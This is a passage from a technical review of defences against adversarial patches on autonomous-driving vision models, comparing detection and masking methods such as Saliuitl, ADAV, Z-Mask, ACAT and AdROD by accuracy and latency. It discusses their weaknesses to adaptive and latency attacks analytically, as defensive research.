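Repairing the image seems harder than detecting the patch. In the SpaNN tests, a nearly identical detector correctly classified 90% of pedestrian images as attacked or clean when the attack used one patch, and 95% when it used two. A driving system that gets an alarm but no repaired image can still respond cautiously.

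Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained patches to lower the detector's score. These patches evaded detection more often, but their ability to hide people fell even faster. That is encouraging, but the test may not have been hard enough. Turning a map into ones and zeros makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, which gives a gradient-based attack little to follow. An attack that doesn't use gradients might do better.

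Saliuitl is slow. The supplement to *Saliuitl* (2025) plots its running time on a T4, a data-centre GPU. With 50 thresholds, it took about two seconds for classification and about five for object detection, which used larger images. SpaNN's detection accuracy hardly improved beyond about ten thresholds. Saliuitl's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of thresholds, so ten would take very roughly 0.4 seconds for classification and 1 second for object detection.

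The small neural network takes under 2 ms, and clustering takes up almost all the rest of the detection time. Clustering is slower on clean images than on attacked ones because activity in clean images is more evenly spread. Nearly every frame a car processes would be clean, so detection would almost always take the longer time.

It could avoid most of that computation by leaving the clusters out of the detection stage. The researchers tried a version whose detector uses only the number of cells above each threshold. On pedestrians with one patch, it recovered the same 59% of images and lost two clean ones instead of one. On ImageNet, recovery fell by less than a percentage point and losses of clean images rose from 0.7% to 1.3%. They say this version needs much less computation but give no timings. The repair would still be slow, but it would run only after an alarm.

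### Concept-Based Masking

Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Masking*, remove the pixels behind the patterns that most influence a prediction. They find these patterns, or concepts, with a method called CRAFT, which they run in advance on images of each class. It approximates the network's activations as

$$A \approx UW$$

where each row of $A$ holds the activations for one piece of an image, each row of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each piece. No entry may be negative, so the method builds every piece by adding concepts together. For a class of dogs, one concept might correspond to ears and another to fur.

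CRAFT ranks each concept by its Sobol index, the share of the variation in the network's output that comes from varying that concept. For a new image, the defence takes the two highest-ranked concepts for the predicted class, maps where each is active, and blurs the 5% of the image's pixels where each map is strongest. The classifier then labels the blurred image. Like Februus, the defence doesn't test whether a patch is present, but it blurs pixels instead of inpainting them.

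The tests used Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They included only patched images that the undefended network misclassified. PatchCleanser, the comparison method, covers parts of the image systematically and must be given the patch's size.

| | Clean images | Patch covering 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
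| Concept-Based Masking | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |

Mehrotra and colleagues halved the number of masks that PatchCleanser normally uses, to make the comparison fairer to a method that isn't given the patch's size. The result therefore doesn't show that their method would beat PatchCleanser in its usual form.

Even without knowing the patch's size, the defence has to blur enough of the image to disable the patch. When the researchers blurred only 2% of pixels per concept, accuracy on the largest patches fell to 52.1%. Their results barely change between 5% and 6%, or between 7% and 8%, but jump between 6% and 7%, as would be expected if the concept maps have 7 by 7 cells, each covering about 2% of the image. If so, the defence would blur three cells per concept at the 5% setting, or at most about 12% of the image in total. That is more than enough for a patch covering 3% of the image,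 but less than half the area of the patches in SentiNet's main test.

The paper gives no running time, but the method could be fast because it does the computationally heavy analysis in advance. For each new image, it needs only the concept maps and a second pass through the classifier, with no gradients. Mehrotra and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it, and they acknowledge that such an attacker might design a patch to manipulate the concept maps.

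### Steps removed and accuracy lost

The effects on clean images look similar at first sight, although the papers measure them on different tasks and in different ways.

| Method | Test before changing the image | Effect on clean images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Februus | none | 1.4–1.7 points less accurate (signs) | 6–30 ms, RTX 2080 |
| Jujutsu | pasting onto two images | 1.7% false alarms (ImageNet) | 346 ms before repair, RTX 3090 |
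| Saliuitl | trained detector | 0.7% of outputs lost (ImageNet), 1.5% (pedestrians) | up to several seconds, T4 |
| Concept-Based Masking | none | 1.9 points less accurate (Imagenette) | not reported |

The test is still useful because it lets a method replace a larger area with fewer false alarms. Jujutsu tried omitting it to handle attacks that aim for any wrong label. Jujutsu then repaired the suspect box in every image, and its false-alarm rate rose to 44%. The box covers a fifth of the picture, and replacing that much often changes the label of a clean image. Februus and Concept-Based Masking avoid this problem mainly by changing a smaller area, and perhaps also because they were evaluated on fewer classes. But a smaller area may not cover the whole patch, which could be why Februus failed against adversarial patches.

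Pasting onto two images instead of several hundred is therefore better than skipping the test. It removes most of SentiNet's remaining work with little loss of accuracy, at least against universal patches with a target label. Jujutsu is still too slow because its importance map takes 340 ms. Piland and colleagues measured 52 ms for a single Grad-CAM map, and the Jujutsu paper mentions Grad-CAM as a possible replacement but does not test that combination.

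None of the four papers tests its method on driving video. Februus is the only one compared with a stated deadline, and that comparison uses average times for single images. Its running time should be steady, because it does the same work on every image. Saliuitl's running time can vary widely, because a clean frame needs only the detection stage, while a frame that raises an alarm may need up to 20 rounds of inpainting, each followed by another run of the object detector.

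## ADAV, which computes gradients only when two frames disagree

Februus, Jujutsu and Concept-Based Masking all start from the label a network has given and look for the pixels that led to it. If a patch makes a detector miss a pedestrian, there is no wrong label to start from. The output is missing a box, and a defender can't tell which one from a single frame.

ADAV (Adversarial Defense for Autonomous Vehicles), which Mu published in December 2024, uses earlier frames of the video instead. It compares the detector's current output with its output from half a second earlier. If the two differ too much, ADAV looks for the pixels responsible, covers them and runs the detector again. It computes gradients, the most computationally intensive step, only when it finds such a difference.

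### Explaining a missing detection

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, write that gradient methods cannot explain a missed object because "there's no starting point to propagate from". A backward pass has to start from a number in the output, which in a classifier is the score of the predicted class. YOLO gives every candidate box four coordinates and scores, then discards the boxes with low scores, including the box for a hidden pedestrian.

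The detector still computes the boxes it discards, so gradients can sometimes be computed from them. *DExT* (2022), which describes a toolkit for explaining detectors, uses the candidate box close to the missed object. In one example, a detector missed a motorcycle because its score was 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5. The resulting map clearly highlighted the tank and the right throttle. But the researchers already knew where the motorcycle was, and a self-driving car wouldn't have that information. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the map for "person", the only class their patches were meant to hide. On a road, the defender would need a map for every class that a patch might hide.

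Methods that don't use gradients can explain missed objects, but they are slow. D-RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, lets the user specify any box and label, even if the detector didn't produce it. It covers random parts of the image, runs the detector on each version, and measures how well the best new box matches the specified one in position, class and objectness. The map highlights regions that tend to be visible when the match is good. With 5,000 random masks, this took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 on a V100, a data-centre GPU.

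*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) describes a search that needs far fewer runs and explains missed objects better than Grad-CAM does. Its faster setting still took 428 runs per image on average. Even with a detector as fast as ADAV's, which takes 16 ms per run, each image would take nearly seven seconds.

Grad-CAM can also do badly on objects that a detector has found. *PhaseWin* (2026), a later paper on the same search, tested Grad-CAM on Grounding DINO, which detects objects from text descriptions. The hottest point on the Grad-CAM map lay on the object for only 17% of the correctly detected objects from COCO, a standard photo collection. Grounding DINO is a transformer, and Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, but Petsiuk and colleagues also got poor Grad-CAM maps on the convolutional detectors YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

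### Comparing two frames

ADAV protects YOLOv5s, a small and fast version of YOLO. Before it discards any boxes, the detector produces the same number of values for every frame of a given size, so the outputs for two frames can be subtracted value by value. The check is the average squared difference:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_i(x) - r_i\big)^2$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the $i$-th output for the current frame $x$, $r_i$ is the same output half a second earlier, and $n$ is the number of outputs.

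Mu measured an average difference of 46.9 with a patch and 25.5 without one. Frames differ substantially even without a patch because the car is moving, so nearly everything in the picture shifts or grows in half a second. The patch less than doubles the average difference, and the averages don't show how much individual frames vary. Some clean frames on a busy street may well differ more than some attacked frames on an empty one.

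If the scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, no two can differ by more than 1, so an average of 46.9 must come almost entirely from the box coordinates. The check would then react more to boxes that move than to boxes whose scores fall, which is a weakness in a defence against hiding attacks. An attacker might exploit it with a patch that lowers objectness without changing the coordinates.

### From the difference to a mask

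After an alarm, ADAV computes which pixels of the current frame account for the change. If it measures the change by $D$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_i(x) - r_i\big)\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x}$$

so each output counts in proportion to how much it has changed. Take just two outputs: the objectness of a pedestrian, which has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, and that of a parked car, which has stayed at 0.8. Suppose that brightening a pixel on the patch lowers the pedestrian's score at a rate of 0.5 and doesn't affect the car's, while brightening a pixel on the car raises the car's score at a rate of 0.6. With $n = 2$, the gradients are

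$$\text{patch: } (0.1 - 0.9)\times(-0.5) = 0.4, \qquad \text{car: } (0.8 - 0.8)\times 0.6 = 0$$

The patch stands out even though the defender never specified a pedestrian. An ordinary Grad-CAM map could leave the patch out because it lowers a score. Here, the score gets a negative weight because it fell, and that cancels the negative sign of the patch's effect on the score.

The example uses plain gradients, but ADAV uses guided backpropagation, a modified backward pass that lets only positive gradients through at each activation function and usually gives a cleaner picture. This method warrants some caution. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that when gradient-based maps failed on Faster R-CNN, they contained large checkerboard patterns. These remained even when the researchers randomised the network's weights, so they can't reflect anything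 the network had learned. The maps were better on EfficientDet-D0, a more modern detector, so YOLOv5s may not have the problem.

Values for single pixels are noisy, so ADAV adds them up in boxes of 20 by 20 pixels. It marks a box as suspicious if its total exceeds the median by more than a set multiple of the interquartile range, the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. Take eight boxes with totals of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 30. The median is 3 and the quartiles are 2 and 4.5, so with a multiple of three (chosen for illustration) the threshold is

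$$3 + 3\times(4.5 - 2) = 10.5$$

and only the last box is marked. If that box held 6 instead of 30, the threshold would be the same and ADAV would mark nothing. A threshold of 15% of the maximum, like the one SentiNet uses, would mark all eight. ADAV's rule therefore gives it a second chance to dismiss a false alarm. It fails if a patch fills more than a quarter of the boxes, because the upper quartile then lies within the patch and the threshold rises with it, but few patches would fill that much of a car's camera image.

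| | Grad-CAM, as used in SentiNet | ADAV |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | the score of one class | the change in the output over half a second |
| Where the backward pass ends | last convolutional layer | the pixels |
| Value for each region | weighted sum of feature maps | sum of pixel gradients |
| Threshold | 15% of the maximum | median plus a multiple of the interquartile range |

Both methods need only one backward pass, which is why ADAV can be fast. Its map is more like Jujutsu's than a class activation map, because its gradients go all the way back to the pixels. Unlike Jujutsu, though, ADAV doesn't need 15 noisy copies of the image.

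### Accuracy and speed

Mu tested ADAV on a T4 GPU, using 100 clean videos and 100 with a patch added digitally. The videos came from BDD100K, a collection of real driving footage from Berkeley.

| | YOLOv5s alone | With ADAV |
|---|---|---|
| mAP on clean video | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| mAP on attacked video | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Speed on clean video | 63 frames per second (16 ms) | 56 frames per second (18 ms) |
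| Speed on attacked video | 63 frames per second (16 ms) | 20 frames per second (50 ms) |

The patches reduced mAP by 0.24, and ADAV recovered 0.14 of that, a little over half. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, because the patch and the mask over it both hide part of the scene. mAP doesn't measure how many people the detector still missed completely.

ADAV takes 50 ms on attacked video. The first detector run and the check take 18 ms and the second detector run takes about 16 ms, which leaves roughly 16 ms for the gradients and the masking. SentiNet's quoted time is 50 times as long as ADAV's total, although it comes from an older GPU.

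The timing on clean frames also gives an upper limit on the false alarm rate. ADAV adds 2 ms to the average clean frame, and its second stage adds at least 32 ms whenever it runs. Even if the check itself took no time, the second stage could have run on at most 2/32 of clean frames, or about 6%. At 30 frames per second, a 6% rate would still mean nearly two false alarms a second.

At that frame rate, a new image arrives every 33 ms. ADAV keeps up on clean video but not under attack, when each frame takes about 50 ms to process. If it processed every attacked frame in turn, the delay would grow by about 17 ms per frame and exceed the 100 ms deadline by the fifth, so it would have to skip frames. If it always took the newest frame, that frame would be at most 33 ms old when processing began, and the result would be ready within 83 ms of capture. The remaining 17 ms would be enough for tracking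 and planning in the system that Lin and colleagues timed, where those steps take about 7 ms, but not in the slower full-size car that He and Shi tested.

The 50 ms may also understate the time the second stage needs. If it is an average over all attacked frames, it includes those where the check missed the patch and ADAV stopped early. If the check flagged three quarters of the attacked frames, those frames would have taken about 18 + 32/0.75 = 61 ms each to go through both stages.

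### Patches that don't cause a sudden change

ADAV's recall was 0.95 for large patches but 0.52 for small ones, so it missed about half of what it should have caught when the patches were small. A patch on a pedestrian looks small in the image when the pedestrian is far away, which is when a car has the most time to brake.

Small patches may matter less in practice, because a patch only works if the camera captures it clearly. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed patch. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 metres away, hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and hid it in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. The detector therefore detected the sign clearly at first and then lost it within a few metres, which supports ADAV's basic assumption. AdROD is also an on-demand defence that relies on this pattern, and it activates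 when a tracked object has been missing for three frames.

The assumption fails for someone who steps out from behind a parked van already wearing a patch. The detector has not picked up this person before, so neither the earlier output nor the current one includes a pedestrian. With no change between them, ADAV may not compute gradients. It also assumes that the first half second of video is clean, which isn't guaranteed if the car is switched on in front of a patch.

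If a patch stays in view for longer than half a second, the earlier frame contains it too, so the two outputs would differ little. To keep detecting the patch, a defence of this kind has to compare the current output with the earlier output as corrected by the mask. Each correction then depends on the one before, and if the defence loses an object once, it may not detect it again.

Mu did not test ADAV against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could try to make a patch that takes effect gradually as the car approaches, so that the output never changes much within half a second. They could also train the patch to keep its own gradients low, and a similar adjustment helped Liang and colleagues' patches evade a Grad-CAM defence. The digital patches may also have made the test easier. A pasted patch can appear at full strength from one frame to the next, which is the kind of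 sudden change ADAV checks for, whereas a printed patch may work on some frames and fail on others.

### Forcing the slow path

An on-demand defence saves time only when its quick check isn't triggered. Anyone who can trigger the check can slow the system down, which is easier than hiding a pedestrian because any large change in the detector's output will do. The attacker could show a rapidly changing picture on a roadside screen, or use a patch that makes the detector report many objects that don't exist. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes DetStorm, an attack that used a projector to create such false detections and increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average. The paper lists ADAV among the defences that have been evaluated only against attacks on output, not attacks on speed.

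Researchers have already forced other systems onto their slow paths. Early-exit networks save time by stopping as soon as they are confident of an answer, and *A Panda?* (2020) shows that small changes to an image can keep them from stopping early. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) describes a similar attack, SlowFormer, which uses one universal patch to make vision transformers process image regions they would normally skip. The patch increased one such network's computation per image by 24%.

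Safety checks are vulnerable too. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes attacks on systems that switch to a fallback whenever they can't prove a prediction to be robust. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of provably robust predictions by up to 95 percentage points, so most inputs went to the fallback. These attacks require access to the training data or the model, whereas an attack on ADAV's check requires only something in front of the camera.

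Whether a slowdown causes a missed deadline depends on the rest of the car's software. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for a system whose stages run one after another. If one stage accounts for a share $f$ of the normal time and an attack makes it $A$ times as slow, the whole system becomes slower by a factor of

$$1 + f(A - 1)$$

Apollo took 74 ms on average in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Suppose, for illustration, that 16 ms of this went on a detector like YOLOv5s. Adding ADAV would raise the normal total to 76 ms, of which detection and the check take 18, so $f = 18/76$. Forcing the second stage raises those 18 ms to 50, so $A = 50/18$, and the total becomes

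$$76\times\left(1 + \frac{18}{76}\times\left(\frac{50}{18} - 1\right)\right) = 108\ \text{ms}$$

which is over the limit, though not by much. On an average frame, it is also within the 160 ms that Apollo could tolerate when someone appeared from behind parked cars.

ADAV's slow path always does the same amount of work, one backward pass and one more run of the detector. An attacker can trigger it on every frame but can't make it run longer, whereas Saliuitl may need up to 20 rounds of repair. However, each unnecessary run of ADAV's slow path may also cover a harmless part of the scene, and an object there could disappear from the output.

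Ordinary driving can have the same effect. When the car turns sharply, leaves a tunnel or has a lorry cut in front of it, the output changes a great deal within half a second. Processing delays already tend to be longest in heavy traffic and near-accidents, and such a check would add to them.

Limiting how often the second stage may run would keep the system within its deadline but weaken the defence. An attacker could use a distraction to trigger the second stage until it reached the limit, then hide the pedestrian. Reserving enough time for the second stage on every frame would be safer. Running it only on demand would then still save energy and avoid unnecessary masking, but the rest of the system could not rely on having the unused time.

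*ARES* (2025) describes a defence that normally runs a fast detector and switches to a much slower, certifiably robust one when it detects an attack. Its frame rate was up to 8.9 times that of the baseline. The paper also provides a formal analysis that checks in advance whether every task can meet its deadline, including while the system is switching between detectors.

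## ACAT, which carries the patch's signature from frame to frame

ADAV computes new gradients and runs the detector a second time on every frame that raises an alarm, even if it found the patch a thirtieth of a second earlier. ACAT (Adversarial-Channel Attention Tracing) instead stores which feature maps the patch excited and uses them to find the patch in the next frame. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2023) designed ACAT for video in *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications*. It uses no gradients and, on most frames, doesn't need to run the detector a second time.

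### Over-activation

ACAT relies on over-activation, the tendency of effective patches to drive some of a network's features far above their normal values. Rossolini (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis, explains why universal patches do this. Suppose that just before the final classification, a network describes a pixel of road with two features, 4 for "road" and 0 for "person", and picks the larger. A patch can change the label by raising the second feature just above 4, but a confident "person" takes a much higher value, say 10. The patch also has to work in many scenes, so it has to push hard enough to outweigh whatever else is there. In general, it needs

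$$\|\hat{h}\| \gg \alpha\,\|h\|$$

where $h$ is the list of feature values at that pixel without the patch, $\hat{h}$ is the change the patch causes, and the bars stand for overall size. The number $\alpha$ is close to 1 when the original features firmly support the right label.

A pixel's influence on a feature falls off with distance, roughly along a bell curve, so a patch needs even stronger activations to change labels far away. This fits the finding in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) that a patch often affects only the area around it.

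The argument applies only to universal patches. A patch made for one photograph, like those of Dutta and Zhang, might succeed with less over-activation. A patch on a pedestrian's chest might too, because it has to affect only the pedestrian.

### Z-Mask

*Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) uses over-activation to locate patches. Its method, Z-Mask, converts each feature value to a z-score, which is how many standard deviations the value is from its feature map's average on clean images. If a feature map averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 7 has a z-score of 10. Like Saliuitl's map, Z-Mask doesn't use a class score, so it can also be used against hiding attacks.

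Clean images also contain isolated extreme values. Like Jujutsu, Z-Mask suppresses them by averaging, but it uses a series of windows, from large to small, and multiplies the results together.

Z-Mask does this in both early and deep layers. The early layers give sharp outlines, but ordinary objects show up there too. The patch stands out more clearly from ordinary objects in the deep layers, but the map is blurred. Z-Mask therefore uses the deep map to choose the region and the early map to trace its edges. Only the eight numbers that set the thresholds need training.

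By the time the patch can be detected in the deep layers, its effects have spread too far through the network to remove, so Z-Mask has to cover the patch in the image and run the whole network again.

Rossolini and colleagues tested it on object detectors and on networks for semantic segmentation, which label every pixel with a class such as road, car or person. The usual score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union (IoU). The IoU for a class is the overlap between the pixels the network gave that label and the correct ones, divided by their combined area, and the mean IoU averages this over the classes. The table shows results for the largest patches, which covered 8.6% of the street images used for segmentation. The random patch is the same size but has no adversarial pattern.

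| Network | Score | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch | Adversarial patch, with Z-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNet (segmentation) | mean IoU | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.220 | 0.621 |
| DDRNet (segmentation) | mean IoU | 0.778 | 0.761 | 0.532 | 0.691 |
| Faster R-CNN (detection) | mAP | 0.357 | 0.308 | 0.164 | 0.300 |
| SSD (detection) | mAP | 0.264 | 0.215 | 0.072 | 0.205 |
| RetinaNet (detection) | mAP | 0.359 | 0.308 | 0.283 | 0.305 |

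With Z-Mask, the detectors do almost as well under attack as with a random patch, so most of the remaining loss comes from the patch blocking the view.

### Finding the patch again

ACAT avoids the second run by looking for the patch only in an early layer, where it can still remove the patch's features before they spread. The problem there is that ordinary objects also produce strong activations. Rossolini and colleagues found that simply adding up all the channels doesn't reveal the patch, so ACAT gives each channel a weight. Written with the same symbols, the two heat maps are

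$$\text{Grad-CAM: } \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right), \qquad \text{ACAT: } \sum_k \sigma_k^{2} A^k$$

where $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map. Both are weighted sums of feature maps. Grad-CAM's weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient of a class score, which takes a backward pass. ACAT's weight comes from the previous frame:

$$\sigma_k = N\left(m_k^{\text{in}} - m_k^{\text{out}}\right)$$

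Here $m_k^{\text{in}}$ is the channel's average value inside the area the defence masked in that frame, and $m_k^{\text{out}}$ is its average everywhere else. The function $N$ sets negative differences to zero and rescales the rest so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. Squaring the weights in the sum increases the contrast between channels.

Take two channels. In the last frame, the first averaged 6 inside the patch and 1 outside, and the second averaged 2 inside and 3 outside. The differences are 5 and −1, which $N$ turns into weights of 1 and 0. In the next frame the patch has moved to the top right, and an ordinary object at the bottom left strongly excites the second channel:

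$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 6\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 9 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad A^1 + A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 8\\ 10 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad 1^2 A^1 + 0^2 A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 6\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The ordinary object is hotter than the patch in the plain sum, but only the patch stands out in the weighted sum. This works even though the patch has moved, because the weights apply to channels rather than to places in the image.

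ACAT smooths this map to suppress isolated spikes, then masks every cell above a threshold. The threshold also comes from the previous frame, and appears to be the highest heat outside the patch plus a safety margin. (The printed formula uses the heat inside the patch, but this is probably an error, because a threshold that high would mask very little.) ACAT then sets the masked features to zero, continues the same forward pass through the remaining layers, and updates the weights for the next frame.

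### Accuracy on video

Rossolini and colleagues tested ACAT on three video sequences from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, with a patch added digitally. They measured the IoU between the mask and the true patch area. Both patches in the table were trained to limit their own over-activation, the first more strongly than the second.

| Network | Limit on over-activation | Z-Mask | ACAT, started from the true mask |
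|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNet | stronger | 66% | 92.2% |
| BiSeNet | weaker | 75% | 92.2% |
| DDRNet | stronger | 70% | 86.1% |
| DDRNet | weaker | 72% | 86.4% |

The comparison gives ACAT an advantage it wouldn't have in a car, where it would have to start from a mask made by Z-Mask or a similar method instead of the true mask. ACAT still had a higher IoU than Z-Mask when it started from Z-Mask's masks, even if it updated its weights only occasionally.

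Without the weights and the smoothing, the IoU was at most 16% on BiSeNet and practically zero on DDRNet. The IoU also depends heavily on the choice of layer. On DDRNet, it fell for the first patch from 86% in the second block to 72% in the third and 52% in the fifth. Cells in the second block are 8 pixels wide and those in the fifth are 32, so masks from later layers spill over the patch's edges.

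The patch in the videos was fairly easy to track because it moved in a smooth wave and its size changed by at most about 1.5% of its normal size per frame. By comparison, a sign 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h grows in the image by about 5% per frame at 30 frames per second. Rossolini and colleagues say that faster-changing scenes would need more frequent updates.

### Nine simulated scenes

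The second test used adversarial billboards in nine scenes from the CARLA simulator, with 50 images of each scene. The images were separate views in random order, so ACAT kept its weights fixed between restarts. The table gives the drop in BiSeNet's mean IoU, in percentage points. Without an adversarial billboard, mean IoU was between 20.6% and 29.7%.

| Scene | No defence | Z-Mask | ACAT, started by Z-Mask | ACAT, started from the true mask |
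|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 6.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

When Z-Mask supplies the first mask, ACAT is only slightly more accurate than Z-Mask alone. Its main advantage is speed, and its accuracy depends heavily on the first mask.

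In scene 8, BiSeNet lost 5.9 points when ACAT started from a poor mask, twice its loss with no defence, and 0.6 points when ACAT started from the true mask. ACAT gets a new starting mask only when its own mask becomes too small. A large mask in the wrong place doesn't trigger this reset, and in scene 8 ACAT used a single starting mask for the whole set of images. Updating the weights might have corrected the error, or might have reinforced it because each update treats the previous mask as correct.

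DDRNet resisted most of the billboards without a defense, except in scenes 4 and 7. ACAT started by Z-Mask cut the loss from 6.5 points to 3.5 in scene 4 and from 12.7 points to 4.3 in scene 7. The ACAT paper reports that Z-Mask alone cut the loss in scene 7 to 3.6 points, but another table in Rossolini's thesis shows that it made no difference there.

### How much time it saves

Z-Mask needs one forward pass on a clean frame and two on every frame in which it detects a patch. ACAT needs two on the first attacked frame and one on each frame after that, so it roughly halves the running time while tracking a patch. In the road test by Cao and colleagues, a patch hid a pedestrian for 69 consecutive frames. Z-Mask would need 138 passes if it detected the patch in every frame. ACAT would need 70, or 76 if it had to restart tracking six times.

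Resets were common in some of the simulated scenes. For 50 images in scene 7, ACAT needed 21 starting masks on BiSeNet and 33 on DDRNet, for totals of 71 and 83 passes, compared with 100 if Z-Mask had flagged every image. The random order of the images probably made resets more frequent than they would be on video.

Besides taking time, a reset can leave one frame undefended if the patch is still there. When the mask becomes too small, ACAT lets the current frame through unmasked, and Z-Mask runs on the next one. The undefended frame may not matter when the patch is too distant to have much effect, but it does if ACAT has merely lost track of the patch.

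ACAT can still take up to two passes on a single frame, so a driving system has to allow for that. But the delay need not build up as it can with ADAV. If a network takes 15 ms per pass and a frame arrives every 33 ms, Z-Mask takes 30 ms on every attacked frame and only just keeps up. At 20 ms per pass, Z-Mask takes 40 ms and falls further behind with each attacked frame, while ACAT is late on one frame and catches up on the next.

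### Patches trained to limit over-activation

The obvious way to attack either method is to train a patch that fools the network without raising its activations so much. Rossolini first tried this against a simpler detector, which adds up the unusually high activations in one layer of the segmentation network ICNet, and varied how much weight the training gave to each aim. When the threshold was set for a patch trained with 80% of the weight on fooling the network, the detector caught that patch and those trained with more, but missed those trained with 60% or less. The more a patch suppressed the activations, the less it lowered the network's score.

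Z-Mask was tested against two attacks designed specifically to defeat it, one that trained patches to spoil the mask and one that trained them to avoid setting off the alarm. On DDRNet with Z-Mask running, neither attack reduced the mean IoU more than ordinary patches did. The patches that avoided the alarm did no more damage than a random pattern.

This is better evidence than most patch defences have, but an average over all pixels and classes can conceal a dangerous mistake. When Rossolini tested the simpler detector on a printed patch, it missed the frames in which the patch changed the labels of fewer than 15% of the pixels around it. He considers the attack in these frames weak, but it could still hide a pedestrian 20 metres away, who covers far less than 15% of a camera image.

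ACAT has had an easier test, because the two patches used on the Cityscapes videos limited over-activation in general and nobody trained a patch to evade ACAT itself. ACAT does not run Z-Mask while it is following a patch, so an attacker could use one patch as a decoy while a second, which excites different channels, goes unmasked. A pattern on a screen could switch between channels and force repeated resets. Because ACAT discards negative differences, it would miss a patch that works mainly by making early channels less active.

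### From segmentation to detectors in cars

All the timings come from a server with A100 GPUs, not from a car's computer. The relative saving should carry over reasonably well, because the number of passes doesn't depend on the hardware. But ACAT can save less time in absolute terms when the detector is fast. YOLOv5s takes 16 ms per run on a T4, so ACAT could save at most 16 ms per frame there, minus the time it needs to compute the heat map.

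Accuracy is harder to predict, because Rossolini and colleagues tested ACAT only on segmentation. They expect over-activation to help in other tasks too, and Z-Mask's results on object detectors partly support this. On more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches, Z-Mask's alarm score had an AUC of about 0.99 for both Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. The AUC is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. However, the clean images came from a different photo collection, so some of the difference in scores may not be due to the patches.

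A fairer test in CARLA compared the same views with and without the patch, in the nine billboard scenes and one scene with the patch on a truck. For both detectors, the AUC was at least 0.95 in five of the ten scenes but below 0.7 in three. In the first billboard scene, it was 0.50 for Faster R-CNN and 0.49 for RetinaNet, but at least 0.95 for both segmentation networks. ACAT can't start following a patch until Z-Mask has detected it.

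Printing weakens both the attack and the signal that reveals it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* reports that patches against segmentation were notably less effective in the real world, and Rossolini notes that a printed patch also excites the features less. ACAT has not yet been tested on a printed patch on a road.

The argument about distance also assumes a convolutional network, so it may not hold for transformers. Rossolini leaves over-activation in transformers to future work, but his CARLA tests include GLPDepth, a transformer that estimates distances from a single image. Z-Mask's AUC on GLPDepth was below 0.5 in eight of the ten scenes. In those scenes, it usually scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. Z-Mask analysed only the network's first layer in that test, so a different layer might work better.

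## AdROD, an on-demand defence tested on stopping at a sign

Wu and colleagues tested AdROD by driving a simulated car towards a stop sign with a patch on it and recording where the car stopped. The tests of SentiNet, ADAV and ACAT did not measure whether a car would have braked.

AdROD runs several altered copies of the detector, on the assumption that a patch optimised against one detector won't fool all of them. It doesn't make a heat map or locate the patch.

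### New detectors for every frame

The copies come from a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. AdROD feeds it random noise and gets different weights each time, so an attacker can't know in advance which detectors the patch will face. Generating every weight of a small version of YOLOv5 this way would take a hypernetwork with 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector has. AdROD therefore keeps the original weights and generates only a correction to them. For a layer with the weight matrix $\Theta$, the new weights are

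$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

where $B$ has only four columns and $A$ only four rows. If the layer is 256 by 256, the hypernetwork has to produce 2 × 4 × 256 = 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This reduces its size to about 10 million parameters.

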